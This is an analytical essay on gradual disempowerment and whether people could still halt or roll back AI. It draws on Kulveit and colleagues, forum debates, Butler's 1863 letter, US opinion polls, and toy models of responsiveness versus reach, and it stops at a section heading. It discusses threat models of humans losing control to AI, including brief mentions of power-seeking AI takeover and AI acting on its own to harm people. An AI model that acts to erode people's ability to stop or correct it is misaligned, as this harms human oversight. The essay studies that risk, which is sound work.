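# Whether Society Could Still Halt or Reverse AI If People Wanted To

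## Gradual disempowerment and the question of stopping AI

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems replace human labour and judgement. It can happen without anyone seizing power. Companies, governments and private people each hand tasks to AI systems that do them better or more cheaply, and together these reasonable decisions leave people with little say over where their societies are going. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment*, when most discussion of extreme risks from AI was about deliberate misuse or a sudden takeover by systems pursuing their own goals. By October 2026 the idea had reached general readers through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (2026).

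Even if AI systems keep doing what people ask, reliably and well, a large majority that wants no more of them, or wants them gone, might have no effect. That seems odd, since a society that gets what it asks for every day should be able to get this too. Whether it is odd depends on how people come to have influence over a society.

### Votes, purchases and being needed

Kulveit and colleagues begin with societies before AI. Economies, cultures and governments broadly produce much of what people want. They call this fit "alignment", a word that AI researchers normally apply to machines. They claim that the fit exists and that nothing about markets or states guarantees it, but not that it is complete or just.

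People influence society partly through deliberate action, such as voting, striking, boycotting and choosing one product over another. They also have influence simply because society cannot run without them, whether or not they are trying to steer it. "Gradual Disempowerment" suggests that this implicit influence may well be more important than the explicit kind. It is hard to see because no society has yet been without it.

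"Gradual Disempowerment" uses coffee as an example. Shoppers in rich countries can count on finding it because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn a living, and the shoppers can buy it mainly because they earn money from useful work too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI does the work, money no longer goes mainly to workers, so they have less to spend and what the economy produces depends less on what they want, even if everyone keeps the right to buy coffee.

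States depend on their citizens for taxes, soldiers, officials and much voluntary compliance. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security forces, and those people can refuse orders. The closest existing example of a state that needs its citizens less is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income. Such states tend to be more independent of their populations, and they can buy the loyalty of the elites and the army. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar where taxes come from AI profits and AI systems do the policing. The comparison is only suggestive, since Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

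Culture is the least clear-cut of the three cases. Ideas have so far needed people to hold and spread them, so an idea that ruined those people tended to die out with them. That limit weakens once AI systems write, select and pass on many of the ideas in circulation.

People would let this happen mostly because of competition. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses ground to a firm that doesn't, and states face the same pressure from other states. The economy, culture and the state may not keep each other in check, because fixing a problem in one can cause damage in another. For example, if the government taxed AI profits and paid every household an income, households could buy goods again. But they would then depend on the state for money, while the state would no longer depend on them for taxes, so they would lose leverage over it.

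The replacement can matter before it is complete. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, describes a likely intermediate stage in which people working with AI outcompete people working alone. If these teams' output differs systematically from what people would have produced using their own judgment, the drift begins while humans still hold the jobs.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

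Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder and a harsher outcome. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth, and may grow richer, but their share of influence shrinks. GDP rises, public services improve, and crime falls. Elections still take place, but politicians turn to AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them, and even what the law currently is. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich in the statistics, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because the supply chains they depend on are no longer profitable.

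On culture, *Gradual Disempowerment* draws a comparison with Indigenous peoples in North America. In some respects their art and knowledge are more vigorous than ever, helped by modern tools and wider distribution, but their cultures have little influence in the states around them.

Relative disempowerment makes stopping AI a puzzle because very little looks wrong from inside it. "Gradual Disempowerment" notes that systems may "continue to function as requested locally" while the civilisation's overall incentives drift away from human welfare. A logistics system delivers the parcels, and a drafting system produces the bill that the minister asked for. Both do what their customers specified, but no customer specifies that society should remain able to manage without the system.

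Still, humans' share of influence could shrink without their losing the ability to stop AI. A shareholder with a twentieth of a company's votes can hold a veto that another with half the votes lacks. Kulveit and colleagues argue about human influence in general, and the ability to stop AI is one part of it that people could lose early or late.

### Who would lose the power?

In the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* on LessWrong, a forum with a long history of debate about AI risk, one commenter accepted that societies serve people partly because they need them, but doubted that humans would end up with no power. The commenter argued that if AI systems do what their owners want, shareholders in AI-run companies should still collect the profits and spend them as they please, so a few humans would hold power. The commenter asked for a concrete story in which shareholders lose their purchasing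 power and no politician can win by campaigning against mass starvation, having been unable to construct one. A co-author of the paper replied that serious disempowerment seemed possible even if the commenter's background assumptions mostly held, and guessed that the assumption about rights for AI systems would fail first. The commenter remained unsure at what point the few humans holding power were supposed to lose it too.

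This is a good objection to the claim that everybody loses, but a much weaker one to the worry that society couldn't stop AI. If only fifty shareholders could switch the systems off, "humanity" could still stop AI, even though the other eight billion people couldn't.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes feedback that deepens the loss of influence but none that slows it, as if people would watch and do nothing. This is a little unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer "not necessarily", arguing that companies growing rich on AI will spend some of the money on shaping policy and opinion. That answer still leaves room for pushback to succeed, and the paper gives no way to estimate how often it would.

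*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that the gradual disempowerment framework rests on an estimate of how well societies serve people now, and that this estimate may be wrong. If, for example, ordinary people never had much say over which technologies spread, AI can't have taken it from them, and an inability to stop AI would be a long-standing condition that people only now have reason to notice.

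### Influence as a counterfactual notion

People have influence over something if it would have turned out differently had they wanted it to. Suppose a tenant likes her flat at 20 degrees, sets the dial on the wall to 20, and finds the flat at 20 all winter. The temperature alone doesn't show that she controls it, because the landlord may heat the whole building to 20 and have left a dial that isn't connected to anything. She has influence if the room would have cooled had she wanted 17 and turned the dial down. If it would have stayed at 20, the landlord's setting just happened to match her preference.

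People influence an outcome if it would have differed had they wanted something else. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, draws on a related idea from the political scientist Robert Dahl, that one person has power over another to the extent that they can get the other to do things the other wouldn't otherwise do. Bales distinguishes several meanings of "disempowerment". AI systems might wield illegitimate power over people, which he calls domination. People might lose the capacity to build decent lives for themselves. Or humanity might lose its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, which he calls disenfranchisement. Bales is writing about takeover by power-seeking AI, but disenfranchisement is the sense that fits here too, and it can happen even if people remain materially comfortable.

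*Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025), a more formal treatment, separates "who can get what" from "who gets what" by varying one person's preferences, holding everyone else's fixed, and looking at what that person could have obtained. Testing whether a population could stop AI requires varying many people's preferences together, which can change the answer in either direction. An electorate that changes its mind changes the result of an election, even though a single voter almost never does. Conversely, any user can close an app, but that doesn't mean all users together could make an army or a hospital give up its AI systems.

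### Two claims that need different evidence

The claim about stopping AI has two parts. The first is that people's ordinary wishes can be followed closely even when people cannot stop AI. This is a conceptual claim, so one coherent example is enough to establish it. Suppose a tenant's heating dial works perfectly between 18 and 22 degrees, but she has no way to turn the heating off. Because she has only ever asked for small adjustments, she has received every one she asked for.

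Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) allow for the same combination in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, defining permanent disempowerment as a loss of influence over civilisation's course that could accompany survival and prosperity. They add that handing decisions to AI isn't disempowerment as long as people keep effective decision rights, can replace the systems, and have institutions that can revise the arrangement.

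One might object that people could use AI that follows their wishes closely to stop AI. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion argued that people don't want bad things to happen, so they will ask their AI what is coming and, on hearing that it is bad, ask what they can do about it. The answer may include new ways of coordinating. But the same commenter noted that a person may want, right now, to avoid causing trouble or thinking too hard about some subject, and an AI that respects those wishes is following the person's preferences even if the person ends up miserable. The conceptual claim still stands, but the exchange suggests that the combination may be less stable than the flat with no off switch, because people can ask AI for advice on changing their situation.

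The other part is that this inability may arise, or has arisen already. This is an empirical claim, and a thought experiment about heating doesn't make it more likely. Kulveit and colleagues believed in January 2025 that people could still intervene. Their proposals included mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue and restrictions on what AI systems may own. But they expected such limits to be stopgaps, because the more value people forgo under a limit, the more they gain by getting round it. They also wrote that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process as a whole. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks the narrower question of whether governments could still restrain AI development if they wanted to. He concludes that they can still keep that option open but may lose the chance to do so, perhaps without any clear sign when this happens.

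People in the industry have sounded more fatalistic at times. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that the passage to powerful AI would be "both turbulent and inevitable". Quartz took his essay to mean that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down. In September Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, which is compatible with his earlier statement because something inevitable can still be delayed. Geo News' *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026) listed the obstacles as competition, geopolitics and the reluctance of the US government. But the government's reluctance is poor evidence about what it could do if it, or its voters, wanted to act.

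### Butler's letter of 1863

The worry is much older than computers. On 13 June 1863 the Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler signed "Cellarius". When the paper reprinted the letter in 1935, it noted that Butler had later developed the idea in "The Book of the Machines", part of his novel *Erewhon*.

In *Darwin among the Machines*, Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life that develops far faster than plants or animals, and in which usefulness to people takes the place of natural selection. He expects people to become to the machines what the horse and the dog are to people. He thinks people will probably be better off domesticated than they are now, because the machines will need them for feeding, repairs and building new machines. This is relative disempowerment with rising living standards. Butler's people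 are safe because the machines can't do without them, though he allows that this might change if machines ever became able to reproduce on their own. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, expect AI to end this dependence on people.

Butler then calls for "war to the death" against machines and the destruction of every one of them. He anticipates the objection that this is impossible in the present state of human affairs. If so, he answers, that proves the harm is done and the servitude has begun, since people have raised a race of beings they have no power to destroy.

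Butler is right to treat the inability itself as the mark of servitude, however pleasant life may be. But he conflates inability with unwillingness when he ends by calling people both unable to destroy the machines and "absolutely acquiescent in our bondage". The people of 1863 could hardly have given up every machine, down to the lever and the pulley, without ruin, and for the most part they had no wish to. Neither a society's liking for its machines nor its reluctance to suffer the harm of giving them up shows that it couldn't give them up. Butler's demand was also about as extreme as possible. Ending the training of more capable AI systems would be a far smaller demand than withdrawing those already in use, and both are smaller than giving up every machine.

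## What counts as a collective wish to halt or reverse AI

People who say today that they want AI stopped usually mean much less than Butler did, and they don't all mean the same thing. Whether society could still stop AI may therefore depend on what they mean by stopping it. For example, withdrawing every AI system in the world within a year might be impossible even if one country could still forbid its companies to train larger ones.

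Anyone testing the claim has to specify what would stop, how far the halt or reversal would go, who wants it and how strongly. A collective wish is a preference that a stated share of a stated population holds about what should happen to everyone. It differs from a private choice about using AI, since someone can use AI every day and still prefer that nobody had it.

### Using a product and wishing it gone

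An experiment on social media suggests a better explanation for that combination than hypocrisy. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel and colleagues asked more than 1,000 college students about TikTok and Instagram. They first asked how much money each student would want for deactivating an account for four weeks while everyone else carried on as usual. Active users wanted an average of $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. Economists normally treat such a figure as the benefit people get from a product, which would mean the platforms were benefiting students considerably.

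The researchers then asked about a deactivation covering everyone who took part at the same university. Each student could either ask for money to accept it or offer money to make it happen. On average, users now offered $28 to have everyone, including themselves, off TikTok, and $10 for Instagram. Students without accounts offered more, $67 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram. All the students had some reason to answer honestly, because the researchers might put their choices into effect.

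A student who quits a platform alone misses the jokes and party invitations, but would miss less if everyone quit. Many users were on the platform partly to avoid being left out, a harm that exists only because the platform does. Bursztyn and colleagues estimated that 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users were worse off because the platform existed. So heavy use of a product doesn't show that its users are glad it exists.

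Something similar could hold for AI at work. A translator who gives up AI by herself loses clients to translators who keep it, and she would lose fewer if the whole profession gave it up. In a July 2026 survey of 5,154 US adults, reported in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 31% of employed people said their job requires AI. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, said people adopt AI because it is "useful, convenient or expected of us". If everybody stopped using AI, the expectation would go away, but they would still be giving up something useful.

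For that reason, the TikTok figures don't carry over to AI. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 42% of US adults use chatbots to search for information and 20% use them to get medical advice. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash gets the same answer whether or not the neighbours ask too, and would lose that answer whether they quit alone or chatbots were shut down for everyone. To measure the trap for AI, researchers would have to ask a group such as accountants how much money they would want to work without it for a month, and then how much they would pay for all accountants to do the same.

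Many people use AI and also want it to slow down. In the Pew survey, 49% of adults used chatbots and 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. Those shares add up to 112%, so at least 12% of adults, about a quarter of chatbot users, must belong to both groups, and the true overlap is probably much larger. In the Rutgers survey, 72% had used a major AI tool and 59% wanted strict regulation, so the overlap is at least 31% of adults. Daily users in that survey were almost as likely to be worried about AI (48%) as Americans in general (half). Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also reports that use is rising while opinion of AI is getting worse.

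None of this proves that AI users are in a trap. A person may like this year's chatbot and dread next year's without contradiction. Such a person would be content if AI stayed as it is.

### From slowing down to going back

In a halt, nobody trains more capable AI systems or puts AI to new uses, but systems already in use keep running. A slowdown is milder because companies still train more capable systems, only later than they otherwise would have. In a rollback, people wholly or partly withdraw AI systems that are already in use.

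Some people want to go beyond rolling back AI and restore society as it was before, with people doing the work again. A hospital can switch off the software that reads its X-rays in an afternoon, but if its radiologists retired five years ago, that won't bring back its old X-ray department. Someone who says that society "can't go back" may therefore be right that the old way of working can't be restored, but wrong if they mean that AI can't be switched off.

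It also matters whether the wish is to stop training, release or use. If a government bans only training, hospitals and banks can keep finding new uses for existing models. If it bans only release, a company may still use its unreleased models internally, and more capable AI could keep changing the economy that way. A ban on one use, such as deciding who gets parole, would still let laboratories train and release new models.

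American opinion is most restrictive when it comes to banning particular uses of AI. Rutgers asked about hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for medical procedures. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision, and 45% to 54%, depending on the decision, said AI shouldn't play any part in it. Granting that wish would require employers and lenders that already use AI for these decisions to stop. About half the public therefore favors what amounts to a partial rollback, though few would describe it that way and many use AI themselves.

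It is harder to tell whether opposition to data centres counts as a wish to halt or reverse AI. In a poll for the Economist in late May and early June, YouGov (2026) found that 60% of Americans would oppose one in their own community, while 48% thought that new data centres were bad for the country. Some of the 60% presumably want less AI. Others want the same amount of AI with the noise and power lines somewhere else, and would be satisfied if the company built in the next county.

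### Whose wish it is

Suppose that two thirds of one country's voters oppose more capable AI, and their parliament closes every AI training centre in the country. Whether the voters have succeeded depends on what they wanted. If they wanted training at home to stop, they have succeeded. If they wanted to live without more capable AI, they may well have failed, because firms abroad keep developing it and their products cross the border. If they wanted training to stop worldwide, they have failed.

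The share of people who want a halt matters as much as where they are. In an online discussion of gradual disempowerment, one participant objected that the argument depends on people now having control they could lose, but includes no definition of that control. In the most extreme sense, humanity has control if whatever it unanimously chooses will happen. The participant thought the claim that people have such control was a bit overstated, and that the weak version of the claim was already plainly untrue. If most citizens of a liberal democracy want a particular company to turn off a data centre and stop running a particular model, legal protections and procedures prevent them from reliably making that happen. Even a supermajority probably couldn't do it reliably, and certainly couldn't do it quickly. Critics could fairly reply that companies already ignore laws and a few people already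 hold most of the power, and that so far this has had little to do with AI.

Another participant was more optimistic about supermajorities, at least on issues people care about a lot. If most voters want something, members of Congress have a reason to vote for it, and a large enough majority of them can probably pass a law. The president would probably agree, and the law might work even if he didn't. A supermajority could still fail because it left out the powerful people, but then the problem would be that power is uneven among humans, not that humans as a whole have lost it.

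The first participant replied that preferences often don't line up in this way, partly because power is unevenly distributed. If most humans have already lost control to a few others, that is bad enough, whatever one calls it. Power could also shift quickly from those few towards very capable AI.

The optimist and the sceptic both have a point, and they are partly talking about different populations. The optimist asks whether humans could stop AI, while the sceptic asks whether most humans could. As with the fifty shareholders in the earlier example, their answers can differ even if both have the facts right.

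The optimist's assumption about the president looks shaky at the moment. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that Donald Trump has pushed back against slowing AI development because he is concerned that China would gain an advantage. Congress needs two thirds of both houses to override a veto. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that in the same poll, 76% of Democrats but only 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. If senators split in the same proportions as their parties' supporters, about 64 of the 100 would hold this view, a few short of the 67 needed.

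It seems fairest to ask what a large majority could do about AI over several years through ordinary legislation, and whether it could do less about AI than about other industries. The argument about disempowerment depends on that difference. If everyone wanted a data centre off, including its owner, its technicians and the local police, somebody would switch it off, so passing a test that assumes unanimity would offer little reassurance. A bare majority that wanted one named building closed within days would fail in any country with courts and property rights. It would have failed against a chemical plant in 1990 too, so its failure would not show that AI is unusually hard to stop.

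### How fast Americans think AI is moving

Most polls close to this subject are about the speed of AI development. Gottfried and colleagues asked people whether AI is advancing "too quickly", "too slowly" or "at about the right pace", and let them say they were not sure. YouGov (2026) asked in early May whether AI development was moving too fast. Three weeks later it put a similar question about AI "advancing" to 1,604 adult citizens, according to Weimer (2026) in *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It*. In September the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked about AI technology in the United States, with the answers "too fast", "about right" and "too slow".

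| Poll, 2026 | Whom they asked | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure or no answer | Too fast, among those with a view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew, 17–23 February (Gottfried and colleagues) | 5,119 US adults | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| Economist/YouGov, 9–11 May (YouGov) | Americans | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% | 71% |
| Economist/YouGov, 29 May–1 June (YouGov) | 1,604 US adult citizens | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
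| AP-NORC, 24–28 September (Labow) | 2,140 US adults | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 65% |

Among people who gave a view, the share answering "too fast" in YouGov's polls rose slightly within a month. The headline figure fell from 71% to 65% because 12% of people gave no view in the later poll, while nobody did in the earlier one. The AP-NORC result is lower even among people who gave a view. This might be a real decline, or it might come from asking about AI in the United States, which could remind people of foreign competitors. More people than usual answered "too slow", which fits the second explanation without proving it.

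A clear majority of Americans thinks AI is developing too fast, and has since at least 2023. Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group, cites an August 2023 poll in which 72% of voters preferred to slow AI development and a March 2026 Ipsos poll in which 66% of Americans agreed that it needs to slow. Companies have not slowed down since the first poll, which might suggest that the wish has no effect.

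Polls give mixed evidence of how strongly people want to halt or reverse AI. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) describes a Fox News poll in which 40% of registered voters called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% called it very urgent. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports on a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, half of whom said that AI was moving too fast. But when respondents were shown a list of 13 issues, they cared least about AI. The poll was conducted for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a politician whom the AI industry had fought during his failed run for Congress. Bores is unlikely to have wanted AI to rank last, which makes the result more believable.

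The two polls are compatible. Voters can call a problem urgent when asked and still choose their representatives on other issues, and a politician who knows this has little to fear from ignoring them. So three years without a slowdown mostly show what happens when a majority puts AI last, and are weak evidence of what it could get if AI were its priority.

Asking what people would give up for something measures the strength of their wish better than asking how urgent it is, and Bursztyn and colleagues did this using dollar amounts. The polls on the speed of AI don't ask whether people would accept higher prices or a longer wait for a new drug in exchange for a slower pace. Some people may also have stopped wishing for what they think they can't have, which matters a lot when judging what is out of reach. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who worries about losing his job to self-driving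 trucks, told the Associated Press that there was nothing he could do to control it.

### Slower, but not stopped

People can think AI is developing too fast without wanting it to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), on a poll published in September, describes the public as wanting to slow AI development but not stop it. Most Americans in that poll worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, so even this fear doesn't seem to make people automatically want a halt.

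Other polls seem to contradict this. In the summer of 2025 the polling company Verasight asked 1,509 US adults about "a temporary pause on developing AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks", to last until stronger regulations are in place. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, 36% strongly favoured it, 31% somewhat favoured it and 16% opposed it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found just under two thirds in favour of pausing its development immediately until developers prove it is safe.

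The institute's survey also found that nearly three quarters of respondents favoured slow, heavily regulated development. Support for a pause and support for slow development add up to far more than 100%, so many people must have backed both, although the two can't happen at once. Most likely they were expressing the same unease twice, since people who want some restriction tend to accept each one when pollsters offer them one at a time.

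A poll that makes people choose is more informative. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a June 2026 poll that asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. When the options were mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful systems, which the institute describes as temporary, 66% chose the standards and 21% the ban. When the options were the ban or no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% no regulation. Support for the ban was three times as high when the alternative was no regulation as when it was safety standards.

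The 21% is the best single estimate of how many Americans want to stop the development of more powerful AI even when they could have strict rules instead. Its margin of error is about four points, and even these voters chose something smaller than a halt, because the ban was temporary and a halt would also rule out new uses of existing systems. In YouGov's poll at the end of May, 22% of Americans agreed that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die, while half disagreed. The two groups may not be the same people, but majority support for a firm ban would be odd when so few people hold the belief that most obviously calls for one.

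Support for a ban would have to grow by about 30 percentage points to get from 21% to a bare majority. Recent changes in opinion have been much smaller. The share of Americans with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively rose from 62% to 67% between 2024 and 2026, according to Gottfried and colleagues. In surveys by Rutgers, the share who say they are angry about AI grew faster, from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in the summer of 2026. If support for a ban grew as fast as that anger, it would take about four or five more years to reach half, and it might not grow at all. All of these polls are American, and about 96% of the world's people live elsewhere.

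Overall, Americans want a slowdown with strict rules, and about half would remove AI from certain decisions. They do not currently want a halt, let alone a general rollback, when standards are among the choices. But the June poll suggests that a majority would already support a temporary ban on more powerful systems if lawmakers gave up on standards and the ban were the only option left.

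## Following small changes of preference without following large ones

A society that promptly makes the moderate changes people want, such as stricter rules, might still be unable to carry out a full rollback if they wanted one. A society might also be able to carry out a full rollback even though it ignores every demand for moderate change.

Responsiveness is how much an outcome changes when current collective preferences shift slightly. Reach is the set of outcomes that some collective preference could bring about within stated limits on time and sacrifice. Anyone can estimate responsiveness by watching ordinary politics, but reach also includes outcomes that nobody has asked for yet, and ordinary politics offers little information about those.

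### Responsiveness as a slope

Political scientists often measure responsiveness as the slope of a line. Matsusaka (2025), in *“Congruence” and “Responsiveness” in the Study of Representation*, writes the line as

Y = α + βY* + e

Y is what a legislator does, Y* is what the constituents want, and e is whatever the line doesn't explain. The slope β measures responsiveness. At 0, legislators ignore opinion, and at 1, they follow it point for point.

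A steep slope doesn't mean that people have what they want. Suppose the minimum wage is $11 and citizens want $10, but then come to want $11. A perfectly responsive government raises the wage to $12 and is still a dollar off, while a government that does nothing now gives them what they want. Matsusaka looked for this problem in 4,192 votes by American state legislators on 33 laws that later went to a referendum, which showed what each district wanted on the same law. For each chamber and law, he calculated the slope and the share of legislators who voted with their district's majority. The slope explained less than 1% of the variation in that share. The steepest slope was in North Dakota's Senate in 2015, where only 36% of votes matched the district's majority. Lax and Phillips (2012), in *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, similarly found that state policy across 39 policies was highly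 responsive to opinion but agreed with the majority only half the time.

Matsusaka's slopes compare legislators from different districts rather than tracking one society as its opinion changes, so they can't be applied directly to AI. Still, if a steep slope doesn't guarantee that people have what they want today, it gives little assurance that they could get something very different.

### The reachable set

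Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and other changing systems, has an exact notion of reach. Das and Ornik (2026), in *Input Matrix Optimization for Desired Reachable Set Warping of Linear Systems*, define the reachable set as all the states to which someone can drive a system from a given start, within a fixed time, using any of the available controls. In symbols:

R(T, x₀) = { x(T) : x(0) = x₀, dx/dt = f(t, x, u), u(t) ∈ U for 0 ≤ t ≤ T }

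For an aircraft, x is its position and speed, u is what the pilot does with the controls, and f is the rule for how the aircraft responds. U contains everything the pilot can do, and T is the time allowed. The reachable set contains every combination of position and speed the aircraft could have at time T after some possible sequence of control movements.

The inputs in U are bounded, because a stick moves only so far and an engine has only so much thrust. Without bounds, the notion would be nearly useless, since a car with unlimited power could be anywhere in the country within a minute. The time limit matters for the same reason.

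For a society, x could be the share of tasks that AI does, and u could be the collective wish, together with what people will give or put up with to achieve it, such as votes, money and some years of inconvenience. The comparison is imperfect, because a pilot chooses a movement to get somewhere, while a population doesn't choose its wishes as a tactic. Reach is about what people would get if they came to want it, not whether they ever will.

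A system that is easy to steer to nearby states may be impossible to steer to distant ones. *Predictive Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions and its Application to Time-Varying Constraints* (2025) defines the two abilities separately. A system is controllable over a region if, for any two states in the region, some input takes it from one to the other in finite time. It is locally controllable if, for any nearby state, some input takes it there without its straying far on the way.

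There is a decent argument that a society that follows small changes in preference can also follow large ones, since it can make a large change in small steps. If those steps keep working as AI use falls, a country that can cut its use by two percentage points should be able to do it thirty times. But people who have only ever seen AI do about 60% of tasks have seen only the first few steps, so they haven't seen whether the later ones would work.

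### Two societies

Let w be the share of tasks that people want AI to do, and y the share that it does. Both are now 60%. In society A, y equals w, except that y never falls below 45%. In society B, y stays at 60% unless w moves by at least 30 points, in which case y equals w.

Suppose that in ordinary times the wish varies from year to year around 60, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. It then lies between 50 and 70 in about 19 years out of 20. Society A gives people what they want almost every year, because it reaches its floor only when the wish drops below 45, which happens about one year in 740. Society B does nothing in ordinary years, so its people could reasonably think that nobody listens to them. By chance alone, their wish would shift by 30 points only about once in 500 million years.

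Then both populations come to want no AI at all. Use in society A falls to 45% and stops there, while use in society B falls to zero.

| | Society A | Society B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responsiveness at 60 | 1 | 0 |
| Average gap between wish and outcome in ordinary years | 0.002 points | 4 points |
| Outcomes within reach | 45 to 100 | 0 to 30, 60, and 90 to 100 |
| Outcome of a wish for 0 | 45 | 0 |

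Society A is as responsive as a society can be but can't get rid of AI, while Society B can get rid of AI but isn't responsive, so neither property implies the other. The numbers are invented and aren't evidence that any real society has a floor.

Oddly, people in society B can have 20 but not 50. If the 30-point threshold is measured anew from wherever use has settled, they could reach 50 by going down to 20 and then back up. An engineer would readily do that, but a population would have to sincerely want 20 first.

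The amount of AI in use doesn't distinguish the two societies either, since AI does 60% of the tasks in both and people in both are content with that. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* similarly criticizes many proposals for tracking the loss of human influence, because AI adoption figures don't separate uses that add to people's power from uses that take it away.

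Real democracies may partly resemble society B. *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (Page and Shapiro, 1983) compared opinion and policy in the United States from 1935 to 1979. Policy tended to change in the same direction as opinion, especially when the change in opinion was large and lasting and people cared about the issue. This suggests that large, lasting shifts are more likely to change policy than small ones, which is encouraging for a public that might one day want AI gone. But a large change in an opinion poll is usually much smaller than a move from 60 to 0, and Page and Shapiro were cautious about how far democratic responsiveness extends.

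### A floor that rises

Now let society A start with no floor, and let the floor rise each year by a tenth of the gap between use and floor. The rule stands in for a population that slowly loses the means of doing without what it uses. Whether anything like this happens, and why, depends on facts about dependence and competition that the example leaves out. If use stays near 60%, the floor after t years is

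60 × (1 − 0.9ᵗ)

It rises by 6 points in the first year, 5.4 in the second, and a little less each year after that.

| Year | Floor | Chance that an ordinary wish falls below it | Measured responsiveness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | practically none | 1.00000 |
| 5 | 25 | less than 1 in a trillion | 1.00000 |
| 10 | 39 | 1 in 70,000 | 0.99999 |
| 15 | 48 | 1 in 150 | 0.993 |
| 20 | 53 | 1 in 14 | 0.93 |

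The last column shows the slope a political scientist would find by fitting a line to a very long run of ordinary years with the floor at that height. If wishes follow a bell curve, the slope equals the share of years in which the wish stays above the floor. A real study has perhaps ten or twenty years of data and some error in its polls, so it could not detect a fall from 1 to 0.99999.

If people had wanted no AI, they could have reduced it to 0 at the beginning, but only to 25 after five years and 39 after ten. Over those ten years they almost certainly got everything they actually asked for. By the twentieth year they would reach the lower limit often enough for somebody to notice, but by then the limit would be 53.

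The people of society A lose the ability to roll back their use of AI. They can still halt it in any year by keeping use at 60%, because the floor rises towards present use but never passes it. They would lose the ability to halt too only if something pushed use upwards whatever people wanted, as competition between companies or states might.

When people decide to limit AI can matter more than how little of it they want. If they decided in year five that 30% was enough and stuck to it, the floor would never rise above 30%. If they waited until year ten and then wanted no AI at all, they would be left with 39%.

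### Why the average misses it

Scoring a society by the average gap between wishes and outcomes means weighting the gap for each possible wish by how often that wish occurs. A wish for zero is twelve standard deviations below 60. Its probability has 32 zeros after the decimal point, so a gap of 45 points there adds almost nothing to the average. Society A would get almost the same score even if a wish for no AI led to AI doing every task.

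The arithmetic is correct, and the weights are right for predicting how satisfied people will be next year, but they don't suit anyone concerned about a wish that people have not had so far.

If every wish from 0 to 100 counts equally instead, society A's average gap is 10.1 points with its floor at 45, and society B's is 9.0. B is slightly better on this measure, although it was about 2,000 times worse on ordinary wishes. A's rising floor also shows up early, since its average gap grows from 0 to 3.0 points after five years and 7.6 after ten. But the measure requires knowing how a society would respond to wishes that nobody has held, and observing ordinary years doesn't show this.

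Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, build an equally weighted measure of this kind as a goal for AI systems that are supposed to protect human power. They consider every goal a person might have, however unlikely the person is to have it. For each goal, they take the probability that the person attains it, discounted for delay, and raise it to a power greater than one (they suggest squaring), so that two certain options count for more than two coin tosses. They then add up the results and take the base-2 logarithm. Someone who can choose any of k goals and be sure of attaining it has log₂ k bits of power.

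The measure can be applied to a society by treating the whole population as one person and each whole percentage of AI use as a goal. With no floor, society A has 101 levels to choose from, or 6.7 bits. After ten years of the rising floor it has 62 levels, or 6.0 bits. The drop is small because every level above the floor is still available. But with the floor at 45, society A scores 5.8 bits and society B only 5.4, even though only B can get rid of AI. Counting options therefore can't settle whether people still have a particular option that matters to them. The measure is also designed for individuals and averages over whatever everyone else might want, so it would need some changes to handle a collective wish.

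A measure that Das and Ornik use for machines such as fighter jets seems better suited to the question of stopping AI. They pick a direction and measure how far the reachable set extends that way from the point where the system would end up with no input. Society A, with its floor at 45, can move 15 points towards less AI and 40 towards more. Under the rising floor, the distance towards less AI shrinks from 60 points to 21 in ten years, while the distance towards more AI stays at 40.

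### Limits, ridges and missing options

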